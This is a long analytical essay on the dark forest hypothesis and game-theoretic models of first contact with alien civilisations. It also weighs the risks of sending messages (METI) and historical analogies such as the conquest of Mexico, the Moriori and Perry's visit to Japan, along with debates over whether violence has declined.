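The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin gave the trap its best-known cosmic form in *The Dark Forest* (2008). A sociologist in the novel starts from two axioms. Survival is the first need of every civilisation, and civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. He then adds two further premises:

- Neither of two distant civilisations can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. Liu calls this a chain of suspicion.
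- Technology can advance explosively, so a civilisation that is harmless today may be dangerous by the time anyone checks on it.

He concludes that a civilisation should keep quiet and destroy any other it finds. *Culture becomes a dark forest* quotes a passage that describes every civilisation as "an armed hunter stalking through the trees like a ghost".

The payoff table shows what each premise contributes. The chain of suspicion keeps p above zero. The technological explosion makes it risky to leave even a weak neighbour alone. Limited resources make peace less valuable, because a neighbour that keeps growing will eventually crowd us out. If that lowered the value of peace from 100 to 85, attacking a peaceful neighbour would be worth more (90) than living beside it. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and striking would be better whatever the other side did. But this competition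 might be millions of years away if both civilisations have plenty of unused stars.

The axioms about survival and resources are not enough to rule out cooperation without the other premises. Ou (2026) proves this with a counterexample in *Dark Forest Theory*. If two civilisations could reliably verify each other's goodwill, they could both put survival first, share a finite universe and still cooperate. This seems right, so the argument depends heavily on whether civilisations can learn to trust each other over interstellar distances.

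*The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, another online essay, objects that the story also assumes civilisations are naturally hidden from one another. If any competent astronomer could find an inhabited planet, keeping quiet would achieve little. But a fearful civilisation might still want to strike the neighbours it could see. If all civilisations were visible, those neighbours would be safer mainly because an attacker would find it harder to stay anonymous.

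### When neither side can translate the other

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue in *A Game of Stars* (2018) that civilisations would find it much harder to build trust than most supporters of METI suppose, because they could not understand each other's messages. They draw on a widely held view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how people use them in a particular context.

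The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn an unknown language, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a local says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "food" or "let's hunt", so the linguist has to point at other things, try the word out and watch how people react. Two civilisations exchanging radio signals cannot do this, because they have no shared surroundings and each question takes decades or centuries to answer. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis accept that radical translation is possible, but only with interaction in a shared context, which an exchange of signals does not provide.

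They conclude that fear could push both sides to adopt the risk-dominant strategy and destroy each other. They therefore consider interstellar contact an underestimated existential risk, but warn that it might be premature to conclude that humans ought to strike first. Their analysis is informal, and Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, points out that it applies a two-player game about the United States and the Soviet Union to first contact.

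One reply is that civilisations able to exchange radio signals do share a context, since they know about hydrogen, prime numbers and the positions of nearby stars. They could probably use these to agree on words for "two" or "star". It is much harder to see how they could then agree on how to say "promise" or "we will leave you alone".

Even perfect translation would not remove the trap. In the payoff table, a civilisation that plans to wait wants its neighbour to wait, and so does one that plans to strike, because its attack is then more likely to succeed. Both kinds would therefore send the message "we come in peace", and the recipient would learn nothing from it. The two superpowers had interpreters throughout the Cold War and still needed inspections and satellites to check what the other was doing. A language barrier makes the trap worse mainly by preventing civilisations from arranging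 such checks.

### Guessing what the other side is thinking

Each civilisation also has to guess how the other reasons. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated two civilisations whose technology improved at different speeds. At each step, one of them could attack, hide or do nothing. An attack always destroyed a weaker civilisation within range but never a stronger one. Each could observe the other's technology only imprecisely, and hiding made a civilisation look weaker than it was.

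In the model, a civilisation scored −1 if it was destroyed. A selfish civilisation lost nothing by attacking, and a "weakly universalist" one lost 0.1. This universalism is very weak, because if we ignore the timing of the threat, such a civilisation would destroy a neighbour to avoid any risk of its own destruction above 10 per cent. A civilisation that considered a neighbour's destruction as bad as its own would never destroy one merely to save itself.

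Kuusela and Roy focused mainly on a strong civilisation that feared a weaker one would overtake it. They compared two levels of reasoning. At the first level, the strong civilisation assumed its neighbour acted at random. At the second, it assumed its neighbour was rational but thought everyone else acted at random.

Selfish strong civilisations always attacked at both levels. Weakly universalist ones at the first level attacked more often the surer they were of being overtaken, because they assumed that their neighbour acted at random and might attack at any moment. At the second level they never attacked, because they realised that a neighbour with the same values would gain nothing by attacking them once it was ahead.

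In the last experiment, the strong civilisation was still weakly universalist but thought there was a 50 per cent chance that its neighbour was selfish. When it was fairly sure of being overtaken, it now attacked in up to about 23 per cent of cases. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, so the exact figure is unreliable, but attacks occurred in all four settings where it was surest of being overtaken. The weaker civilisation, which had hardly ever hidden before, hid in 30 to 50 per cent of cases.

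Thinking about the other side's reasoning stopped the attacks when the two sides knew each other's values, but some attacks returned when they were unsure of those values. The paper's title, which attributes the trap to higher-order reasoning, therefore covers only half of the result. If this result is right, a good civilisation may still attack unless it can recognise that its neighbour is good too.

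### Why an attacker might hold back

Kuusela and Roy deliberately left out delay, failed attacks and revenge. These are the main reasons Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, thinks a rational civilisation would rarely attack another just because it might become a threat. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side will attack if the other could still destroy it in return.

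American strategists once debated a similar attack. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed to President Eisenhower that the United States provoke a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten it. The reasoning was that if war was bound to come, it was better to fight early. The United States never provoked such a war. Korhonen partly credits moral and political objections, but thinks the fear of losing even a few cities was a major reason.

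An interstellar attacker would have far worse information than the Joint Chiefs. Korhonen estimates that even if the galaxy contained a million evenly spread civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker's knowledge would then be at least 400 years out of date when its weapon arrived, because light from the target takes 200 years to reach the attacker and the weapon takes at least 200 years to reach the target. A weapon arriving at Earth today would have been built to defeat the Earth of the 1620s. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay would be almost 900 years. The rapid technological progress that the attacker fears would make its attack less likely to work, because the target could advance so far during the delay.

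The attacker would also have to kill everyone, including people in distant space habitats or on ships that had already left. At a growth rate of 1 per cent a year, 5,000 survivors could become seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen mistakenly gives little more than 700 years, which would require 2 per cent. Either period is short for an attacker that hoped to be safe for a million years.

A civilisation that exterminates a neighbour also shows any observers that it is dangerous, and it may not know who they are. They might be more advanced aliens, or colonies founded by the victims or even by the attacker's own species. Philosophers have made the same objection to Hobbes. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* reports the argument that anyone who attacks first in a lawless world marks herself as the person the others should eliminate first. Dam quotes a similar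 argument by Chao Yu, who concluded in 2015 that a civilisation that discovers another would be safest neither observing nor eliminating it, because a hunter who shoots a child may attract other hunters.

Finally, a target that looks weak might be a trap. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilisation worried about hostile neighbours might imitate the signals of a primitive one to see who attacks. Suppose an alien civilisation thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that we will one day destroy it, and that attacking us would remove this risk. If it also thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that our signals are a trap set by someone able to destroy it, attacking is the more dangerous choice.

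Korhonen combines the attacker's difficulties into one formula. To escape punishment, the attacker must identify all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no witnesses able and willing to act. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that something goes wrong is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185.

If it is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance is about 0.34. He thinks this would make most civilisations cautious. Drawing on studies of nuclear deterrence, he suggests that an attacker might be deterred by the threat of losing between 1 and 10 per cent of everything it has.

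The formula probably overstates the danger of attacking. Survivors might never learn who attacked them, or might decide to hide. An attacker would also compare the 18.5 per cent with the danger of doing nothing, and might attack anyway if it thought that danger was 50 per cent. But the formula shows that the 90 in the payoff table could easily be too high. If the attacker had only an 80 per cent chance of survival after attacking a peaceful neighbour, the threshold for striking would rise from 25 to 40 per cent.

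Korhonen argues that a civilisation too advanced for anyone to punish would also have no need to fear us, and so would have no security reason to attack. This covers only attacks motivated by fear, and he accepts that his analysis doesn't apply to xenophobes or to aliens who think that killing us is a sacred duty.

Korhonen thinks the most dangerous neighbour may be one that has spacecraft but lives in only one planetary system, because a single attack could destroy it. A one-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would hit a planet with about twice the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. A frightened civilisation might not wait to find out whether the probe was scientific. He therefore worries more about humans launching fast interstellar probes than sending messages.

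His comparison with the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb, is less reassuring than he makes it sound. He says any aliens listening to us must assume that we get closer to being able to retaliate every year. That could deter them, but the same prospect made some American strategists want to attack the Soviet Union at once.

Jebari and Asker (2024) offer a different reason for restraint in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. They argue that if we found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many more that we had not found. Suppose that either civilisations are so rare that we had a one in a million chance of having a neighbour within 50 light years, or they are common enough that the chance was one in ten. If we thought these equally likely and then found a neighbour, we should conclude that the second was 100,000 times as likely as the first.

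If all civilisations attacked on sight, a crowded galaxy should not stay crowded. Jebari and Asker therefore infer that in a crowded galaxy something may prevent civilisations from attacking, such as the fear of witnesses, though their argument doesn't require knowing what it is. If we and our neighbour both reasoned this way, each would think the other unlikely to attack, and neither would be in the trap of attacking out of fear.

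The first step is convincing, but the second depends on how we found the neighbour. If it had been broadcasting loudly for 10,000 years and nobody had destroyed it, that would be good evidence of restraint. If it had started a century ago, as we did, any attackers might still be on their way. If we had barely detected it because it was trying to hide, hiding might be what had kept it alive, as the dark forest hypothesis predicts. The neighbour would also have to make the same inference, and we might be unable to check that it had.

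### Dam's result about parties nobody has seen

The two-player table leaves out both Korhonen's witnesses and Jebari and Asker's multitude. Harvey Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, asks in his preprint how much unseen parties like these could change the decision to strike. Of the 16 earlier treatments of the decision he examined, ten deal only with a fixed list of players. In his own model, no civilisation can know that its list of neighbours is complete.

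In his main example, A has found B and knows that B is an aggressor that will attack at every step after the first. The example has three steps, and A wants to be present at the start of as many as possible. A has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. B's attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time, and A's succeed 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose first that nobody else acts. If A does nothing, it is certain to be there for the first step and has a 0.9 chance of being there for the second. B then attacks, so A's chance of reaching the third step is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.008. The expected total is

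1 + 0.9 + 0.008 ≈ 1.91 steps.

If A strikes at once, there is only a 10 per cent chance that B will still be there to attack it in the second step. A's chance of reaching the third step is then 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.99), or about 0.73, and the expected total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.73 = 2.63 steps.

Striking is better by 0.722 steps, before rounding. With only two players, the decision looks easy.

Now suppose there are others whom A has not seen, and that they behave in the way that most weakens the case for striking. They destroy B immediately, so A has no need to strike, and they attack A if it has struck but protect it if it has held back. Striking then gives A about 1.9 steps, 0.9 fewer than the roughly 2.8 it gets by holding back.

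Let w be the probability that unseen parties act. Even in this worst case, striking is still better on average as long as

(1 − w) × 0.722 > w × 0.9,

which means as long as w is less than 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445. Below this threshold, A should strike whatever it believes about the unseen parties' behaviour. Above it, the answer depends on what A thinks they would do. If they would destroy B without reacting to A at all, for example, holding back would give A no advantage. So Dam does not claim that striking becomes a mistake at 0.445, only that knowledge of B is no longer enough to justify it.

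He proves that, however much A knows about B, this threshold is below one half for every course, including collaboration, unless A knows that every other choice would destroy A. Even below the threshold, A can know only that striking is better on average given its beliefs. It cannot know that striking is actually better, because the unseen parties may exist.

The threshold falls as A looks further ahead, from 0.398 with six later steps to 0.039 with 200, because a powerful protector might help A. On its own, A has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step and can expect to last for only about ten steps, which limits what it can gain by removing B. A protector could keep it alive for nearly all 200. If nobody would help A, the threshold with 200 later steps is 0.474, about the same as with two. So if a civilisation planning for the distant future should almost never rely on a case for striking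 first, the main reason is the small chance of a very valuable rescuer, rather than the danger of hidden enemies.

The threshold also depends on distance. With six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the nearest unseen party would need five steps to respond instead of one. In Dam's analysis, A cannot rely on this distance because it can never be certain that there is no unseen party nearby.

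Dam shows that a strike can make unseen enemies less dangerous to A, even though it reveals A to them. Suppose that a strong enemy is about to attack A and has only one attack to use. A's strike on B reveals A to a second, weak enemy, which attacks first and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. The strong enemy now thinks A may already be dead and uses its attack on someone else. In Dam's seven-step example, A can expect to survive for 4.87 steps if it strikes and only 1.97 if it does nothing, although the strong enemy has no fear of A. The example is odd, but it shows that the possible presence of unseen parties doesn't always make restraint the better choice.

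The result is useful mainly for testing other people's proofs. If someone claims to have proved, using a two-player model, that a civilisation must strike first, or must not, Dam's theorem shows how small the chance of outside interference must be for the conclusion to hold regardless of how outsiders behave. It is less useful as advice, because a civilisation with good reason to think that witnesses punish aggressors more often than they punish bystanders could ignore the worst case and decide on that basis.

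### What the models assume about values

Other formal treatments from 2026 show how much depends on what the modeller thinks civilisations want. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, turn the situations in Liu's novels into a series of games. In one, which Dam describes, many civilisations discover the same planet. Each gains v if someone destroys it, and the one that launches the attack loses c. Everyone would prefer someone else to do it. In equilibrium, the chance that at least one civilisation attacks approaches

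1 − c/v

as their number grows. If an attack costs a tenth of what it gains, the chance is about 90 per cent. Navarro and Pereau write that "a world-killer will always emerge", which is too strong, since there is still a 10 per cent chance that everyone leaves it to someone else. More importantly, they assume at the start that every civilisation benefits when the planet dies. In another of their games, staying hidden is always the best choice, but they have already assumed that a civilisation which reveals its position invites destruction.

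Ou's later theorems give conditions under which two civilisations that have found each other will both strike. They also show that a striker does worse when more third parties might see the attack. Kwan Hong Tan found, in simulations that Dam also summarises, that a dark forest emerges under only some conditions.

| Model | What a civilisation wants | Who else might interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis | Safety, with peace preferred to war | Nobody |
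| Kuusela and Roy | Its own survival, with little or no objection to killing | Nobody |
| Korhonen | Security without unacceptable losses | Undetected witnesses |
| Navarro and Pereau, attack game | The death of any planet it discovers, preferably at someone else's expense | Others that want the same |
| Ou | Its own survival above all | Third parties that see a strike |
| Dam | To go on making decisions for as long as possible | Unseen attackers and helpers |

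Most of these models give little or no weight to a civilisation's concern for its neighbours. That is reasonable for testing whether fear alone could cause a war, which it could. But we can't use the models to argue that most aliens would attack, because they largely leave out values that might prevent an attack.

### Whether to send messages

The strategic case against METI is that nobody can attack us deliberately without knowing where we are, and a message reveals our location. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that the location of any alien civilisation we discovered would also be dangerous information, because anyone with a powerful transmitter could contact it and start the game on behalf of everyone else. Keeping the location secret would be difficult, though, since other astronomers would need it to check the discovery.

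Korhonen considers METI a relatively low-risk strategy. He argues that aliens with technology not far beyond ours would be deterred, and that aliens too advanced for us to harm could probably find us without a message and would have little reason to attack. These two cases don't rule out a civilisation in between that could destroy us, fears what we might become, and can't quite detect us without a message. A message would make the greatest difference to a civilisation like that, though we don't know whether any exist.

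Sending a message might also calm a nervous neighbour. Anyone can claim to be peaceful, but transmitting also reveals our position, which a civilisation planning a surprise attack would be reluctant to do. However, a civilisation setting a trap would transmit precisely because doing so looks peaceful. Aliens who suspect that our message is bait have a reason not to attack us, but also a reason not to trust us. Supporters of METI therefore can't assume that the same message would both reassure aliens and deter them from attacking.

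Dam's model begins after one civilisation has located another, and it has no separate option for sending messages. METI groups, however, have so far transmitted to stars where nobody has found a civilisation. If we did find one and knew that it would return our cooperation, collaborating would be better than doing nothing in the model. In one of Dam's examples, with 60 later steps, this holds as long as the chance that unseen parties act is below 0.459, whatever else we believe about them. If we assume that none of them would help us, the limit rises to 0.85. A friendly reply from one star would therefore not show that contact was safe, because others might be listening.

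Humans can also wait. If we stay silent for another century, we lose whatever an earlier conversation would have brought us, but we can still transmit afterwards, with better telescopes and perhaps with settlements away from Earth that would make us harder to destroy. We cannot recall a message once it is sent, because nothing can overtake a radio signal. This is a good reason to postpone METI even for someone who thinks most aliens are friendly, though it is weaker if we expect to learn little by waiting or urgently need help.

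## The record of unequal contact and moral change among humans

Nobody has met an alien, but humans have often met other humans with much better or worse weapons. Hawking drew on those meetings when he compared an alien visit to Columbus's landing. Counterbalance reports that he defended his fears by saying "We only have to look at ourselves". More hopeful people point out that humans have outlawed slavery and stopped burning heretics, so they expect an older civilisation to have improved even more.

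### What the Columbus analogy needs

An argument by analogy starts from two cases that are alike in some ways and infers that they are alike in another. Contact with Europeans was a disaster for Native Americans, and contact with aliens would resemble it, so it would probably be a disaster for us. The resemblances have to include whatever caused the disaster. In the Americas, the likely causes were these:

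- The visitors came in person and stayed.
- They could overpower the people they found.
- They wanted land, gold, labour or converts.
- Neither conscience nor fear of anyone else stopped them from using force.
- They carried diseases to which the locals had no immunity.

We have good reason to expect that alien visitors could overpower us. The other similarities to unequal contact among humans are much less certain, so it helps to know how much each of them contributed to the deaths in the human cases.

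### The Spanish in the Americas

Columbus reached Hispaniola, the island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, in December 1492. The population historian Massimo Livi-Bacci estimates that 200,000 to 300,000 Taíno lived there. In 1514 Spanish officials counted about 26,000. The first recorded smallpox epidemic did not reach the island until the end of 1518, so smallpox can't explain this fall. Colonists had killed many Taíno in raids and forced many more to dig for gold, which broke up families and left too few people to grow food. Some historians suspect that an earlier epidemic, perhaps influenza, also contributed.

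In Mexico, disease killed far more people than fighting did. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in August 1521. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, many from the rival state of Tlaxcala, fought on his side. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated that central Mexico had about 25 million people before the invasion and about one million by 1605. Other historians put the starting figure at less than half that, but nearly all agree that most of the population died.

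The surviving records allow a rough division of the deaths:

- **Massacres.** Cortés reported that his men killed 3,000 people in two hours at the city of Cholula.
- **Conquest.** The siege of Tenochtitlan, in which people died of hunger as well as in the fighting, probably killed at least 100,000.
- **Disease.** Rodolfo Acuña-Soto and colleagues (2002) put the deaths from smallpox in 1519–20 at 5 to 8 million. They attributed another 5 to 15 million deaths to an epidemic in the 1540s, and 2 to 2.5 million to one in the 1570s.

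Even the lowest of these estimates for disease add up to 12 million, 120 times the figure for the siege. But the categories overlap, because hungry, overworked people whom colonists have driven off their land are more likely to die of an infection. Nobody knows how many would have survived if the colonists had been kinder.

Disease was the biggest killer in the Spanish conquest of Mexico, but alien germs probably could not infect us, so an alien invasion might not bring epidemics. That might also make the invasion less likely to succeed. Smallpox helped the Spanish by striking Tenochtitlan months before the siege and killing the Aztec ruler. However, the Taíno population had collapsed before the first recorded smallpox epidemic, so a conquered people can be nearly destroyed without such an epidemic.

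### The Moriori

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, a chief called Nunuku had forbidden war, and the Moriori had kept his law for 24 generations. When a British crew shot a Moriori man in 1791, the elders decided that their own people were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting future visitors.

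In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on an overcrowded European ship. They had lost their land in earlier wars and had heard of the islands from Māori who sailed with seal hunters. Many were weak from the voyage, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. When the visitors turned hostile, 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight, pointing out that they outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's law was a sacred covenant, and their view prevailed.

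The invaders killed about 300 Moriori at first and enslaved hundreds more. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863. The other 1,260 or so died in captivity, at the hands of their captors, from European diseases or from what the Moriori called *kongenge*, meaning despair. Nobody has reliably counted how many of these later deaths were due to each cause. In 1862 only 101 Moriori remained.

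Enslaved Moriori also grew potatoes that the invaders sold to whalers and on the Australian goldfields, according to Richards in *Chatham Islands*. In 1870 a court awarded 97.3 per cent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, though almost all the Māori had returned to the mainland.

This case is in some ways more informative than Columbus's. The two peoples were closely related, so a difference in intelligence can't explain what happened. The invaders had some guns but were heavily outnumbered. The most important difference was that they were willing to kill, while their victims chose not to resist.

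The Moriori are also the nearest human example of the civilisation that Sagan hoped for. They had learned to live without war and extended that restraint to strangers, which is some evidence that a society at peace with itself can also be peaceful towards outsiders. But the Moriori had no means of reaching anyone else, and their restraint did not survive contact with people who lacked it. If the same is true of alien civilisations, peaceful ones may exist but not be the ones that visit us.

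### Perry in Japan

Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy entered Edo Bay, now Tokyo Bay, in July 1853 with four warships. Japan had about 30 million people but no modern navy, and its rulers had restricted contact with the West for more than two centuries. Perry made it clear that he might use force, and he returned with a larger fleet in February 1854. On 31 March, without fighting a battle, he obtained a treaty that opened two ports.

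The visit still did harm. In 1858 cholera arrived, apparently on an American warship, and killed tens of thousands of people. Treaties signed the same year exempted foreigners from Japanese courts and took away Japan's control of its import taxes, which it fully recovered only in 1911. The old government fell at the start of 1868, and the civil war that followed killed roughly 8,000 people. But no foreign power colonised Japan, its population kept growing, and by 1905 it had defeated Russia in a war and begun to build its own colonial empire.

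Japan did well largely because it was less vulnerable. Smallpox had been present there for centuries, so a new outbreak could not kill most of the population. The Americans mainly wanted trade, coal for their ships and help for shipwrecked sailors, which Japan could grant without giving up its land. Perry's steamships were only a few decades ahead of anything the Japanese could build, so Japan caught up within a lifetime. Aliens might also want something we could easily grant, but we could hardly catch up in a few decades with a civilisation a million years ahead.

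### Objections to the analogy

In the second chapter of *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014), George Michael grants that Hawking's argument has intuitive appeal but calls it misguided. He argues that a civilisation would cross interstellar space only for some major purpose, and that plundering the Earth would be neither practical nor desirable. Like the other objections about resources, this is a reason to doubt that aliens would come to raid the Earth, but not that they would come to settle it. It also depends on the visitors knowing what they will find. Columbus was looking for a route to Asia, and the Spanish learned of Mexico's silver only after they had arrived.

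Larry Klaes, who writes about space exploration, argues that aliens need not share the instincts of Earth's creatures, and that the harshness of space would force its inhabitants to work together. But sailors on long voyages also had to work together, and some of them conquered the people they reached.

The anthropologist Kathryn Denning of York University in Toronto objects to how people use this history. In *What First Contact Would Really Mean* (2012), she says the standard story of Columbus or Cortés makes her want to roll her eyes, because historians have revised so much of it in the last few decades. One example is the importance of Cortés's allies. The story of a few hundred Europeans toppling an empire suggests that technology decided everything, but the conquest of Mexico also shows how outsiders can exploit existing quarrels. Aliens might be able to exploit humanity's many quarrels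 in the same way.

Denning (2010), in *The History of Contact on Earth*, asks whether episodes of unequal contact are merely rhetorical illustrations or could be useful data about how humans behave. They can be data about humans if we study many of them, not just the most famous. Their value as data about aliens depends on how much aliens resemble us, which historical research can't determine.

She also thinks the usual account leaves out the survivors. In an interview with the Canadian magazine The Walrus, she called the effect on the Americas a cataclysm and a genocide, but pointed out that many Indigenous nations are still alive. For those who survived first contact, there was also friendship, intermarriage and a slow merging of societies.

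*Stranger danger* (Hickman and Boatright, 2017) calls this "blithe reassurance" and replies that no Guanches (the first people of the Canary Islands) or Tasmanians are left to dispute it. "Blithe" is unfair to someone who used the word genocide. The examples are also poor, because thousands of living Tasmanians trace their descent to the island's first people. Many people likewise thought the Moriori had died out in 1933, but 738 people claimed Moriori descent in the 2013 census (Davis and Solomon, *Moriori*).

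But Hickman and Boatright are right about what matters for a decision. They estimate that the population of the Americas fell by up to 90 per cent. A similar collapse today would leave about 800 million people alive. Even if their descendants one day built an admirable society with the newcomers, Hawking's warning would still have been justified.

They widen the comparison to other species, since aliens would not be human. Their list includes modern humans and Neanderthals, the first Americans and the mastodons, and brown rats and the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile. Every encounter ended badly for one side. However, they chose these cases as examples of bad outcomes, so we can't use the list to estimate how common such outcomes are. They admit they have no case of two unrelated species that were both as intelligent as humans, and that all their cases come from Earth and involve physical contact.

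Less famous meetings can end differently. The Norse who reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago had iron weapons, and the sagas describe them killing eight men at an early meeting. The local people fought back, and the Norse, who were few and far from home, soon gave up. Distance could protect us in the same way if aliens had to send settlers, but not if they only wanted to destroy us.

An essay in Daily Maverick claims that contact led to violence even in the few cases when the visitors meant to protect the people they met. The Royal Society initiated James Cook's 1768 voyage to help measure the distance to the Sun, and its president urged Cook to treat shedding the blood of the people he met as a serious crime. In October 1769, on the day Cook first landed in New Zealand, one of his men shot a Māori man dead, and his crew killed several more over the next few days.

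If aliens only send messages, conquest may be the wrong comparison. NASA's *Archaeology, anthropology and interstellar communication* reports that a group advising NASA on the history of contact recommended treating analogies as rough guides and concentrating on the spread of ideas. The Psychologist gives the example of Arabic numerals reaching Europe. The mathematician Fibonacci promoted them in 1202, and in 1299 the bankers' guild in Florence was still forbidding its members to use them in their accounts. The numerals spread over several centuries without anyone conquering Europe. A message from aliens might be equally harmless, as long as it was not designed to hurt us.

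### Whether people have become kinder as they became cleverer

*Stephen Hawking, Morality, ETI, and How We've Evolved Past a Murderous Past* (2017) argues that there are good reasons to think aliens would not be out to harm us. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, gives the fullest evidence that humans have become less violent. Pinker estimates that European homicide rates fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. He estimates that about 15 per cent of people in societies without a state died in warfare, on average, compared with about 3 per cent worldwide in the twentieth century, even counting genocides and man-made famines. He also describes the decline of slavery, judicial torture and cruelty to children and animals.

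Pinker gives several causes for the decline in violence, including stronger states, trade and the growing influence of women. He also credits reason, which he compares to an escalator, an image borrowed from Singer. During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. The gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning. Pinker suggests that people used to thinking abstractly find it easier to step outside their own point of view and imagine being on the receiving end of their actions. He calls the result a "moral Flynn effect".

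This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Many things rose during the twentieth century, including people's height, so they all correlate with one another. Test scores were also rising in the decades before the Second World War, which killed about 3 per cent of the world's population. In January 1942, 15 officials met at Wannsee, outside Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and eight of them held doctorates. Pinker can reply that he is describing an average tendency, with terrible exceptions. The studies of giving and cooperation also suggest some link between intelligence and decent behaviour. But a single well-educated country did enormous damage, and we might meet only one alien civilisation, which could also be an exception.

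People's treatment of animals is probably the closest guide to how a powerful species treats a weaker one, and it has both improved and worsened. Most countries now have laws against cruelty, and most have stopped hunting whales. Yet humans kill about ten times as many land animals for food as in the early 1960s, while the human population has less than tripled. Greater concern for animals did not prevent this, because most people who felt it still wanted cheap meat.

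Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016) challenged Pinker's argument about war. They collected more than 500 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with at least 3,000 deaths. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. The average death toll of past wars is therefore a poor guide to the true average, because the sample may not include the worst war that could happen. They concluded that the true average is considerably higher.

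They also examined the gaps between large wars and found no trend. After scaling past deaths to today's population, they found that wars with at least ten million deaths have been more than a century apart on average. Suppose such wars arrive at random, once every 130 years on average. The chance of going 80 years without one is then

e^(−80/130) ≈ 0.54.

The peace between the great powers since 1945 is about what we would expect from luck alone. Aaron Clauset (2018) calculated that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

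Pinker answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism by saying that he had never claimed a great war was impossible, and that his book discusses the same statistics. His case is also stronger than Taleb's on homicide, torture and slavery, which don't depend on a few huge events. Cirillo and Taleb's result doesn't show that the danger of war has stayed the same, because great wars are so rare that a real decline would be hard to detect. But Pinker's case remains unproven for major wars between societies, which are a better comparison for contact with aliens than everyday violence within them.

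Peter Turchin, in *Aliens*, accepts that violence has declined per head but denies that this makes peaceful contact likely. (He is not the Turchin who wrote with Denkenberger about catastrophic risks.) In his view, the rate fell mainly because people learned to cooperate in ever larger groups, which suppressed violence among their own members. Suppose a band of 100 people loses one member a year in war, while a country of 100 million loses 100,000. The country's death rate is a tenth of the band's, but its army would be far more dangerous to outsiders.

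Turchin adds that wars between culturally different peoples are more likely to lead to atrocities, because most people are reluctant to kill other humans and find it easier when they see the enemy as less than human. Aliens would not need to persuade themselves that we aren't of their kind. Even if they held all life sacred, they might find some of our customs repugnant and abolish them by force. His explanation fits parochial altruism and the case of Nazi Germany. It fits less well with Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807, which happened largely because British citizens campaigned on behalf of strangers on another continent.

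### Caballero's estimate

Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, tried to estimate from human history how likely humanity would be to invade another inhabited planet once it could travel to nearby stars. He assumed that aliens would be equally likely to invade us. By then we would be what astronomers call a Type 1 civilisation, which he defines as one that uses 10¹⁶ watts.

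| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find each country's share of invasions, 1915–2022 | 158 invasions by 51 countries | United States: 14 invasions, or 8.86% |
| Multiply by its share of world military spending | United States: 38% | 3.37% for the United States, about 5.14% for all countries |
| Divide the total by the number of countries | 195 | 0.026%, with an upper limit of 0.028% |
| Project the recent decline in invasions | 1.15% a year for 259.5 years | 0.0014% |
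| Multiply by the number of civilisations in the galaxy | 15,785 | 0.22 hostile civilisations |
| Divide by the number of habitable planets | 40 billion | 5.52 × 10⁻⁸% |

The last figure is meant to be the chance that a planet we message has a hostile civilisation. Caballero compares it with the yearly chance of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hitting Earth, which he gives as 10⁻⁶ per cent. He concludes that we could send up to 18 messages before the danger matched that of such an asteroid, or 18,000 before it matched that of a smaller one that could still cause a global catastrophe.

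The final division contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 0.22 by 40 billion gives 5.5 × 10⁻¹², or 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cent, so the published figure is 100 times too high for its inputs. Correcting it makes sending messages look safer, but the earlier steps have much worse problems.

The first step doesn't measure how often countries invade one another. A country's share of 158 invasions would be the same if every country had invaded ten times as often, and so would the final answer. The third step also lacks a clear justification. Caballero's formula for a weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, which would give nearly 6 per cent, but he divides by the number of countries, 195, and gets a figure more than 200 times smaller. Neither number is the chance of an invasion in a year, a century or any other period.

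The projection then extends a trend seen over about 50 years across the next 260, and assumes aliens have followed the same path. If invasions became 1.15 per cent more frequent each year instead, the result of this step would be about 0.54 per cent, nearly 400 times higher. Nobody has shown that using more energy makes a civilisation less likely to invade. Denning (2006), in *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, had already criticised a similar attempt to extrapolate from human wars and population growth to the lifetimes of alien civilisations. She warned that "the graph is not the mechanism", meaning we can't tell whether a trend will continue, or apply to another species, until we know what causes it.

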